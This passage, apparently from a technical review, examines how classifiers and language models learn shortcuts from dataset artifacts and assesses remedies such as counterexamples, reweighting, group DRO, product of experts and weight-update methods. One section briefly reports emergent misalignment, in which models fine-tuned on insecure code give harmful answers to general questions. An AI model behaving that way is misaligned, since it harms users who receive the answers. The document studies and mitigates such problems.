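Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions, which usually need a web search, and mathematics problems, which usually need Python code. Choosing between the two tools is in effect a classification task. In each run, they attached a cue to every question of one type. Some cues, such as a tag that looked like an entry in a web index, suggested searching, while others, such as the header of a programming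 notebook, suggested code. They then put the cue on the other type of question and measured how much more often the model used the wrong tool.

During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The table shows the range of changes in unnecessary tool use when the cue was present.

| | Cue attached to factual questions in training | Cue attached to mathematics problems in training |
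|---|---|---|
| **Cue suggests searching** | +7.7 to +39.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| **Cue suggests code** | 0.0 to +3.5 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |

The increases in the bottom-right cell were no larger than those in models trained without a cue. A substantial shortcut formed only when the model was getting better at the task, the cue's meaning fitted the tool, and the correlation was strong. With one of the search cues, the effect was clear when at least 80% of the examples with the cue were factual questions, and almost disappeared at 70%.

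Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes a model more vulnerable to shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior preceded a reward. If the model isn't earning more rewards over time, training has little effect on how it chooses tools, with or without the cue. The study also compares two tasks within a single model, with one run per condition, so it doesn't show that a more capable model would learn more shortcuts.

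In a test for shortcuts, a model's resistance to artifacts is informative only if the model has also learned the task. A small GPT-2 that was only guessing and a Qwen model that hadn't improved at mathematics both seemed resistant. The same problem weakens Xin's null result on multiple-choice questions, where the model had barely learned to answer.

### More room to adapt

Developers often fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces *W* with

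*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only *A* and *B*. The number *r*, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. At rank 1 there are 8,192 trainable numbers for this matrix, and at rank 64 there are 524,288, compared with about 16.8 million in *W* itself.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested in *LoRA Users Beware* whether a higher rank makes shortcuts more likely. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts of only one class. Their gap is the accuracy on test texts with the same kind of insertion minus the accuracy on clean test texts, so unlike the artifact gap, it doesn't involve conflicting examples.

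The effect of rank depended on how many tokens the researchers inserted. When they put one token into half of the affected training texts, the gap grew with rank in their smallest model (22 million parameters). When the inserted tokens made up 10% of each affected text, the gap shrank with rank, from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 8.3 at rank 16 and 7.0 at rank 64. The researchers argue that a low rank limits memorising when the artifact is faint, while a high rank leaves room to learn the real task when the artifact is prominent.

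Their own results suggest that the second effect may have more to do with incomplete training. At rank 1, the gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000. The 7.0-point gap is about the same as the gap at rank 64 after 500 steps. The rank-1 model may have needed longer to learn to classify clean reviews.

The gap can also understate how much a model relies on the artifact, because it can't be larger than the model's error on clean texts. A model that gets 95% of clean texts right can gain at most 5 points from an inserted date, even if it always follows the date when there is one. In one experiment, researchers trained a rank-64 model on data in which a single date marked one class, then added such a date to all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 24,686 of them to that class. Small gaps in stronger models, such as the roughly 0.9 points for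 Llama-3-8B on film reviews, are therefore weak evidence that those models ignore the artifact.

The gap didn't vary consistently with model size in this study either. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points on film reviews under heavy insertion, much larger than the gaps of the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. On a set of commonsense questions, raising the rank narrowed the gap in some models, barely changed it in others and widened it in one. Mateos Salles and colleagues are right that neither a larger model nor a higher rank removes the problem, but their data don't support a general rule about which rank is safer.

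### When the claim holds

The claim that stronger classifiers are more prone to shortcuts is most secure when "stronger" means a higher in-distribution score, and then only if the artifact agrees with the correct label in most test examples and the candidate classifiers differ in how much they use it. The problem then comes from how the developer chooses among candidates, so the developer can end up with a worse classifier without ever training a larger model.

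More trainable parameters make a model more prone to shortcuts when it can memorise the examples that conflict with the shortcut, and memorising them is easier than learning the rule. The evidence comes mostly from image networks and simulations, and from training that gives rare groups extra weight. The LoRA results don't settle whether adaptation capacity has the same effect in language models.

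Larger pretrained language models are generally not more prone to shortcuts. If the training data include some examples where the shortcut and the intended rule conflict, a larger or better pretrained model can often learn more from them, although the paraphrase results show that this can fail. Without such examples, both rules fit the data equally well, and a larger size doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the intended one. Developers therefore have good reason to use the stronger pretrained model, but should compare the candidates on conflicting examples before choosing one.

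## What changes to the training data help?

The most direct remedy is to add counterexamples, examples where the artifact and the intended rule give different labels, and to label them by the rule. When the two always agree in the training data, a classifier can fit the data by learning either one, but only a classifier that follows the rule gets the counterexamples right.

Counterexamples to the artifact are difficult to label when the rule is hard, because labellers have to apply the rule without help from the artifact. Suppose a developer collects 100 counterexamples and the labellers get 90% of them right. Then 90 labels favour the rule and 10 favour the artifact, a net advantage of 80. People judging deception are an estimated 54% accurate. At that accuracy the net advantage is only 8, so the developer needs ten times as many counterexamples to get the same advantage. Labellers who use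 the artifact themselves do even worse, because these are exactly the examples it gets wrong.

### How many counterexamples does it take?

The feature-strength study tested counterexamples on pairs of perfectly confounded features. The researchers added examples from the two missing cells of each grid to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and linear probes, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training data. Lovering and colleagues had reported shares, but their training sets all had 2,000 sentences, so a larger share always meant a larger number.

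The idea of learning as compression suggests why. An artifact that gets some labels wrong needs extra bits to correct them, and the number of bits depends mostly on how many exceptions there are:

| Training examples | Counterexamples | Share | Bits needed to correct the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 469 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 808 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 4,690 |

If this is right, a developer with plenty of aligned data doesn't have to throw any away. But the calculation assumes that the model can apply the rule without error. If the model applies it with only 85% accuracy, an ideal learner would use the artifact whenever it matches more than 85% of the labels, so the share of counterexamples matters. The study's result therefore probably holds best where the problem is salience, and less well for rules that the model can barely apply.

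In another experiment, the researchers added one whole cell of the grid to the training data and tested the model on the remaining one. With language and code, the grid could look like this:

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | Training, labelled "code" | Added to training, labelled "code" |
| **Prose** | Test | Training, labelled "prose" |

The added cell rules out sorting by language alone, but the rules "it is code" and "it is code or it is in Spanish" both fit all three training cells. Only Spanish prose can distinguish them, because it satisfies the second rule but not the first.

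Across all 663 pairs, adding the third cell moved nearly every classifier toward the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats. The model followed the intended feature on the fourth cell in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the artifact was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature, which is consistent with the limited size of that shift. When the artifact changed the whole text, as leetspeak does, adding the third cell barely helped.

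Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. This is unfortunate because developers may have only three cells for lie detection. A developer who gets a model to lie by threatening it can easily collect honest answers given under the same threat, but lies told without any pressure are much harder to find. A detector trained on the other three cells could learn to flag only lies that come with a threat. It would then miss unpressured lies, which the developer most wants to catch.

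### Edits that change the label

People can also make counterexamples by editing existing texts, a method called counterfactual augmentation. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to revise film reviews to make positive ones negative and negative ones positive, without making unnecessary changes. In the original reviews, "romantic" was associated with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. The workers had no reason to change these words, so each one appeared in both a positive and a negative version of the same review and no longer predicted the label.

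The researchers compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on about 3,400 reviews, half original and half revised.

| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, using word counts | Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Linear, using word counts | Originals and revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
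| BERT | Originals and revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The gains on revised reviews may partly come from the model learning how these workers edit. BERT could tell originals from revisions 77.3% of the time, so the edits left detectable patterns. Tests on other sources are more convincing. The mixed data raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

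The workers also edited SNLI sentence pairs, rewriting either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on ordinary SNLI pairs after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on an equally large mix of original and edited pairs. The same hypothesis now appeared with different labels, depending on the premise, so memorising tell-tale words helped less.

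Revising and checking the examples cost $10,778. A revision took four or five minutes, and three other workers checked each edited sentence pair. About 9% of the sentence-pair data was discarded. The texts were film reviews and photo captions, which almost anyone can judge. Turning a truthful statement into a convincing lie, or a weak argument into a sound one, would take more skill, and so would checking the result.

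### When edits bring artifacts of their own

The main objection to counterfactual augmentation is that people edit in predictable ways. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a caption about two children eating pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true, and an editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, "two" appears equally often in true and false hypotheses, and the model learns to ignore numbers, even though they are part of the intended rule.

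In Joshi and He's simple linear model, editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than not editing at all. If the rule and the artifact are equally informative, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the rule's total signal.

Training on one kind of edit can make a model worse at handling another. A RoBERTa model trained on 700 SNLI pairs plus 700 edited versions in which people had only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions. It scored 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation, while a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs scored 69.3% on those edits.

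Using many kinds of edit reduced this problem, but the full set of edits also strengthened the familiar link between negation and contradiction. On a test where negation was misleading, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

The benefit also shrank with better pretraining. Training on edited rather than ordinary SNLI data made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Unlike ordinary data, the edits apparently did not keep adding new kinds of evidence as the dataset grew.

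### Edits that keep the label

A developer can instead change only the artifact. If someone translates the Spanish comments in a piece of code into English, it is still code, so nobody has to apply the rule again. This is a big advantage when the rule is hard, provided that the original label was right.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits without retraining the classifier. Suppose a classifier infers people's occupations from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A second language model writes a version of each biography for each gender, and the method averages the classifier's predictions over the versions.

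The reason this works is close to the ideal-learner calculation. Under their assumptions, a well-trained classifier's log-odds for a version with artifact value *s* are

log-odds from the rule alone + ln [*P*(*s* | yes) / *P*(*s* | no)]

The second term depends only on the artifact. Suppose it is +2.2 nats for one value and −2.2 for the other, and the rule alone gives a text log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%. The classifier gives the two versions probabilities of 96% and 23%, which average 60%. If the rule gives a log-odds of −1 instead, the average is 40%. The averages are less confident than they should be, but they put the texts in the right order. Matton and colleagues prove that the order is always right under their assumptions, so the averages have as high an AUROC as the best possible classifier that ignores the artifact.

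The tests covered six language models and two text-classification benchmarks. The target was the performance of models fine-tuned on data in which the artifact had been balanced. The best method, which chooses between weighting each version equally and weighting it by the probability the classifier's own model assigns to it, came close to that target in many cases.

The method can't help a classifier that has learned only the artifact, because such a classifier gives every text the same pair of predictions and therefore the same average. For this reason, Matton and colleagues exclude perfect confounding from their theory by requiring that every artifact value occur with every label in training. A developer facing perfect confounding would have to add the edited texts to the training data.

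Both uses depend on knowing the artifact and being able to change it without changing anything else. A name or a pronoun is easy to change this way, but a news agency's house style is much harder. Even simple edits can change the right answer, as some of Ravuru and Srivastava's did.

### Generating a cleaner dataset

Researchers have also used language models to write the whole dataset. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new labeled sentence pairs. They discarded pairs when a classifier trained on the original data had low confidence in the label.

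Next they filtered out artifacts using the *z* test that Gardner and colleagues had proposed for single words. They extended it to word pairs, sentence length, shared words and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. The filter builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features most strongly tied to each label in the data so far, then rejects any new example that pairs one of those features with that label.

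This filter rejected about 85% of the pairs from the SNLI generator. GPT-2 had learned the artifacts from its training data and was reproducing them, so adding its unfiltered output would have made the problem worse. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further to avoid the words that led to rejections.

Training on the filtered version of MultiNLI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%. BERT's accuracy also rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on the hard part of SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model fails, but fell from 90.5% to 88.1% on the ordinary SNLI test, where the artifacts help. Stronger models gained less on average across the harder tests, with RoBERTa-base improving by 2.3 points and RoBERTa-large by 1.2.

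For a hard rule, the labels are the weak point, because they come from a generator and a classifier that both learned from the biased data. A classifier that relies on an artifact will tend to have low confidence in the correct label when the artifact points to a different one, so the confidence check could discard the most useful examples. Wu and colleagues found that most of the discarded examples were ungrammatical or wrongly labelled, which suggests that the check did little harm in their case. It could do much more harm on a task where the classifier is often wrong.

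Newer generators write better text, but a model that can apply the rule is still needed. *CoBA* (2025) has a large language model break a text into short statements of subject, relation and object, change some of them, and write a new text from the result. The method is meant to counter several artifacts at once, and the paper reports gains on both in-distribution tests and other data.

### Rebalancing the data that already exists

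Filtering and rebalancing need no new text. A developer can drop examples where the artifact agrees with the label until it no longer predicts the label, or give more weight to examples where the two conflict. Ravuru and Srivastava dropped examples, using the patterns their pipeline had found. Each pattern is a line of code, so they ran it over the training set, sorted the examples by label and pattern, and cut the groups to equal size. They then retrained part of the classifier on the balanced sample. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.6 points. For toxic comments, worst-group accuracy matched the 70.1% achieved with human labels of the identities mentioned.

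In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to balance thousands of words at once, rather than a handful of known patterns. They searched for training example weights that would give each common word (3,866 of them in SNLI) the same total weight under every label. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the weighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples where a word had its usual label and examples where it had an unusual one.

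The difference remained highly significant on SNLI and on a dataset of duplicate questions. It was no longer detectable on QNLI, which had shown only weak signs of bias. Networks trained from scratch on the weighted data were also biased on all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the only source of the bias.

Incomplete balancing is part of the reason. On SNLI, the average imbalance per word fell by only about 30%, compared with about 70% on the other two datasets. The researchers also report significance levels, which don't measure how large the remaining bias was. Examples with unusual labels may also simply be harder. Still, the researchers' two explanations are worth taking seriously.

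One limit of reweighting is that it adds no variety. In SNLI's training data, 2,368 examples containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. To balance the word across SNLI's three labels, each of those 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. The model would still train on only 13 different sentence pairs, and it could memorise them without learning when "nobody" is compatible with another label. This fits the feature-strength study's finding that the number of counterexamples is what matters.

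Balancing single words can also unbalance combinations of them. In a sample of 200 word pairs from SNLI, the average imbalance doubled from 0.059 to 0.122. It also rose on the other two datasets. A model can pick up the old correlations through these pairs. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the data may not be enough to remove bias. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that reweighting a fixed set of examples is not enough, because they did not test adding new counterexamples.

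### Changing a chat model's training data

The clearest recent evidence from a larger model concerns a habit of phrasing rather than classification labels. Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", and traced this to more than 100,000 training examples. When a problem had parts marked "1." and "2.", the answer contained the phrase 93% of the time.

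They trained new versions on different mixtures of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it deleted. When no training example contained the phrase, the model never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining. In the other mixtures, the model used the phrase more often as the number of examples with it rose, and less often as the number without it rose. This effect was very predictable, but the case was easy because deleting a fixed phrase takes no judgement and the model had no difficult rule to learn in its place.

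A second experiment is closer to classification. Tülu 3's training data has about 250 questions that wrongly credit someone with an invention, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that correct the mistake. The model learned to object to the form of the question, and it later denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. These questions make up less than 0.03% of the training data, so a shortcut can form from a tiny part of a dataset if nothing similar contradicts it.

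Removing some of these questions reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so it kept the behaviour the developers wanted. The counterexamples were easy to write in this case, because anyone can look up who invented the lightning rod.

The 250 questions belong to a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that set also lowered the rate of false denials, so both contributed. A developer who audits each part of the training data separately could miss this. These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers followed three other habits through Tülu 3's later training on preferences and rewards, some grew stronger and others weaker, and they found no way to predict which would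 grow stronger.

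## Can a different training method keep the artifact out?

A developer who can't fix the data can still change how the model learns from it. Most methods for this try to make the artifact less useful for lowering the loss. They differ mainly in how much the developer must already know about the artifact.

### With labels for the artifact

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, with the same groups as for worst-group accuracy. If *L*(*g*, *θ*) is the average loss on group *g* for a model with weights *θ*, the method looks for

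min over *θ* of [ max over *g* of *L*(*g*, *θ*) ]

The harder the rule is to apply, the more group DRO lowers overall accuracy and the less accurate the resulting classifier is in each group. The invented learner from earlier can apply the rule with 85% accuracy or follow an artifact that matches 90% of the labels. Ordinary training makes it follow the artifact and score 90% overall. Group DRO favours a classifier that ignores the artifact and scores 85% in every group, which lowers overall accuracy by 5 points. If the learner could apply the rule with only 60% accuracy, the same method would lower overall accuracy by 30 points and leave every group at 60%.

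Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO alone fails in large networks. A network that fits all its training data has almost no loss in any group, so the method has nothing left to improve, even if the network has only memorised the conflicting examples. Combining group DRO with a stronger penalty on large weights or with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on a sentence-inference task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. The method can't help under perfect confounding, because the groups in which the artifact conflicts with the label are empty.

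Last-layer retraining takes less compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) starts from the idea that ordinary training already teaches a network the features it needs for the rule, but the final layer gives the artifact too much weight. The developer trains the network as usual, then retrains only the final layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group.

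Retraining only the last layer can work only if the frozen layers represent the rule. Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the complex features while a simple one was available, so a new final layer could not have used them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst groups but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

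### With a biased model in place of labels

Sometimes nobody has labelled the artifact, but the developer can build a model that has little else to go on, such as a classifier that sees only the hypothesis of a sentence pair. Product of experts uses this biased model during training. It multiplies the biased model's probabilities by those of the main model:

*p*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*_bias(*y*|*x*) · *p*_main(*y*|*x*)

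The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. The developer holds the biased model fixed and trains the main model so that the combined prediction fits the labels. Afterwards, the developer discards the biased model and uses *p*_main alone.

Multiplying the two models' probabilities adds their log-odds, which gives the same sum that the ideal learner computes, with one term for the rule and one for the artifact. Since the biased model already supplies the artifact term, the main model only has to learn the rule term.

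An example's gradient correction is still proportional to 1 − *q*, but *q* is now the correct label's probability in the combined prediction. Suppose the artifact matches 90% of the labels, the biased model predicts the label it indicates with 90% confidence, and the main model starts at 50%.

| Training | Correction per aligned example | Correction per conflicting example | Net push toward the artifact | Push toward the rule |
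|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Product of experts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 − 0.09 = 0 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

At least at the start of training, nothing pushes the main model toward the artifact, but the push toward the rule is also weaker. The table's figures are for a model that can apply the rule perfectly. If it applies the rule correctly only 60% of the time, the push falls from 0.18 to 0.036. Under perfect confounding, a fully confident biased model predicts every label correctly, so the corrections fall to zero and the main model learns nothing.

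*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports results from April 2026 for a 14-million-parameter model trained on SNLI. With product-of-experts training, accuracy fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

The training divided each example's loss by the biased model's confidence in its top label, raised to the power 1.5. Despite the title, this isn't the product formula. It reduces the weight of examples on which the biased model is confidently wrong, which a true product of experts would emphasise most. The comparison of different exponents is simulated, so it doesn't support the choice of 1.5.

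The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in its results table. The higher figure can't apply to the same test, because two models that score 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right on at least 46.8% of the examples, which is more than the reported agreement of 45.00%. If 45.8% is correct, a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model that often, and the ordinary model's agreement was only four points higher, so there wasn't much excess agreement to remove.

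### With neither

A developer who knows nothing about the artifact can try using one model's mistakes to train another. In Just Train Twice, the developer trains an ordinary model for a few epochs (passes through the data), picks out the training examples with high loss, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second network, and gives more weight in the second's training to examples that the first gets wrong. Both methods rely on the assumption that a model learns the artifact first, so that its early errors are mostly on examples where the artifact conflicts with the correct label.

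These methods often fail to raise worst-group accuracy. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared them without using artifact labels for training or model selection. On CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 55.6%, while Learning from Failure lowered it to 49.4%. On the celebrity photographs from the blond-hair task, both methods lowered it from 50.5%, Just Train Twice to 42.1% and Learning from Failure to 34.0%.

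When a rule is hard, labellers make mistakes too, so the early model's errors are less informative. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 texts with two possible labels, suppose the artifact agrees with the rule on 9,700 texts, the early model follows the artifact exactly, and some labels are wrong at random.

| Share of wrong labels | Conflicting texts with correct labels that the early model misses | Aligned texts with wrong labels that it "misses" | Share of the upweighted texts with correct labels |
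|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 297 | 97 | 75% |
| 5% | 285 | 485 | 37% |
| 20% | 240 | 1,940 | 11% |

In both columns of missed texts, the label contradicts the artifact. Telling the valuable texts from the bad ones requires the rule, which the model hasn't learned. Product of experts has the same weakness because it also gives these texts its largest corrections. The last row is plausible for lie detection, where GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the labels in Hopkins and colleagues' data.

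Too few errors can also be a problem. Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of their toxic-comment comparison because BERT's error rate was only about 3%, which they considered too low for upweighting to work.

### Swapping one artifact for another

Real datasets usually contain several artifacts, and a developer may know only one. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six tasks to test this case. Each dataset had a known artifact (a particular word or number) and a hidden one (an overlap between the two texts in a pair), which were independent of each other and of the rule. The researchers trained BERT with and without measures against the known artifact.

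Product of experts removed almost all reliance on it. On their scale, 0.5 means that a feature has no influence on the predictions and 1 means that the predictions always follow it. Reliance on the known artifact fell from between 0.85 and 0.99 to about 0.5 on every task. Reliance on the hidden artifact rose on every task:

| Task | Reliance on hidden artifact: ordinary training | Reliance on hidden artifact: product of experts | Accuracy without artifacts: ordinary training | Accuracy without artifacts: product of experts |
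|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sequence starts with the larger number? | 0.53 | 0.60 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Which has the larger sum? | 0.61 | 0.63 | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Is either sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13? | 0.69 | 0.99 | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Synonym or antonym? | 0.75 | 1.00 | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Does a statement with "and" and "or" follow? | 0.64 | 0.75 | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Whom does the pronoun refer to? | 0.73 | 1.00 | 50.2% | 50.6% |

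Once the known artifact no longer lowers the loss, the model can lower it with either the rule or the hidden artifact. BERT couldn't learn the rules for divisibility and pronouns, and on those two tasks it switched almost completely to the hidden artifact. A developer who tested only for the known artifact would have concluded that the training worked. Simply giving less weight to examples that the known artifact solves caused the same switch. A third method, which makes the model less confident on such examples, caused less switching on the hardest tasks, but the model didn't learn the rule there either.

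The researchers then removed the hidden artifact, leaving the known one as the only shortcut. Product of experts raised accuracy on the first task from 86.7% to 95.2%, but left accuracy on divisibility and pronouns at 50.2% and 52.8%. This is the clearest evidence that these methods can correct a model's preference among features it can learn, but can't give it an ability it lacks. BERT is an old model, and a newer one could learn some of these rules, but it would have the same problem with a rule that is too hard for it.

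In a separate test on the synonym task, more label noise made both reweighting and product of experts rely more on the hidden artifact. More training data made both methods more effective. Deleting the examples that contain the known artifact worked worst when most examples contained it, because little data was left.

### Different winners on different tasks

In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods, using groups defined by the patterns they had discovered automatically. No method performed best on both main tasks. The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts, and its worst-group accuracy on toxic comments.

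| Method | HANS | Toxic comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | No meaningful gain | 71.8% |

The 12.6-point gain on HANS came from product of experts with group weights. Last-layer retraining, the best method for toxic comments, lowered BERT's ordinary MultiNLI accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. The researchers suggest that a new final layer can't separate the grammatical patterns involved in inference, which are spread across three labels. Retraining the last layer presumably works better for toxic comments because a mention of someone's religion is easier to discount.

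Another method, called LEACE, erases the artifacts' directions from the model's activations. It lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by about 15 points, probably because word overlap and negation are also part of the evidence a good classifier needs.

A training method can improve accuracy on the worst group while reducing it on others. Using product of experts, the researchers compared UNMASK's patterns, which include mentions of identity, with a simple list of the words most associated with each label. For all eight identities, the UNMASK version was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. It raised fewer false alarms about comments that mention a religion or race but missed more abuse aimed at those groups, which a moderation team might not want.

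### Changing the weight update

Two methods from 2026 work on the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Any such change Δ*W* to a weight matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + ...

Each piece detects one direction *v* in a layer's input and adds one direction *u* to its output, with strength *σ*. GRASP blocks the largest piece, while spectral compression keeps the largest pieces and deletes the rest. The two methods therefore rest on nearly opposite assumptions about where the artifact is.

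Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, introduced GRASP in May. They argue that if every training example shares an accidental property, all the examples push the weights the same way and their pushes add up. A varied task pushes in many directions, so none of its pieces grows as large. The method has three steps:

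1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA.
2. At each layer that LoRA changes, record *u*₁ and *v*₁, the directions of the largest piece. Discard everything else from this run.
3. Fine-tune again from the original model, and at each step subtract from the gradient its component along *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ.

The model keeps whatever information it already had about the property, but training can't easily make it rely on the property more. The researchers tested models fine-tuned to write text, not classifiers, and measured unwanted side effects on unrelated subjects. One side effect was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to general questions.

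| Training data | Side effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score: ordinary | Task score: GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 59.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Subtly bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial posts, 70% right-leaning | Probability of a right-leaning answer on politics | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

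The first result is impressive, although the 59.1% includes incoherent answers and falls to 4.0% without them. In the third experiment, the model's probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336 before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. Both kinds of training also made the model's financial advice worse. It scored 1.69 originally, 0.99 after GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning.

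GRASP may suit classifiers less well, for a reason that its own theory makes visible. With enough data, the theory guarantees that the match between the largest piece and the artifact is at least

1 − 2 / (*s*√*m*)

where 1 is a perfect match, *s* is how many times stronger the artifact's average push is than the task's, and *m* is the number of directions over which the task spreads. With *s* = 5 and *m* = 25, the match is at least 0.92. With *m* = 1 the guarantee falls to 0.6, and blocking the largest piece could remove most of the task as well. Writing code involves many different skills. A yes-or-no classifier has one decision to make, and the rule and the artifact both push its output toward the same two answers, so *m* may well be small.

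Sun and Troitskii (2026) tested classifiers in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, published in June. Their method needs no second training run. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights, subtracted the original weights to get the change, Δ*W*, and added only the largest pieces of Δ*W* back to the original model. They tried this with three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets: CivilComments, MultiNLI, and one each for duplicate questions and fact-checking.

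In all 12 combinations, the accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups shrank by between 23% and 68%, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The abstract mentions a fivefold reduction, but 68% is about threefold. The best results came from keeping only 5% to 20% of the pieces. Deleting the largest pieces or random ones worked less well, as did limiting the size of the update from the start by training with LoRA at a similar rank.

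Sun and Troitskii describe the method as needing no group labels. The compression itself doesn't, but they chose how many pieces to keep by looking at the gap, which takes group labels to measure. Some of the improvement may also come from undoing the fine-tuning. It takes about three quarters of the pieces to account for 90% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared *σ*), so keeping a tenth of them discards much of what the model learned. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from selective removal of the shortcut. Shrinking the whole update evenly would be a useful comparison.

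They also tried perfect confounding, by adding a marker to every negative film review in the training data. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on a balanced test. Keeping 5% of the pieces raised this to 87%, but the original model had scored 88% before fine-tuning, so compression had mostly undone the fine-tuning. That is fine for film reviews, which the original model could already judge, but it doesn't help with a rule the original model can't apply.

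This experiment is also hard to reconcile with GRASP. A marker shared by every negative review should dominate the largest pieces, yet its influence had almost disappeared while the top 5% remained. Perhaps LoRA and full fine-tuning distribute what they learn differently across the pieces. Until someone runs GRASP and spectral compression on the same fine-tuned classifier, a developer has little basis for choosing whether to cut the largest or the smallest pieces. Spectral compression is also riskier when the model is learning a hard rule. If weak and inconsistent patterns end up in the small pieces, as Sun and Troitskii suspect, a rule that the model has only half learned may be there too and be cut with them.

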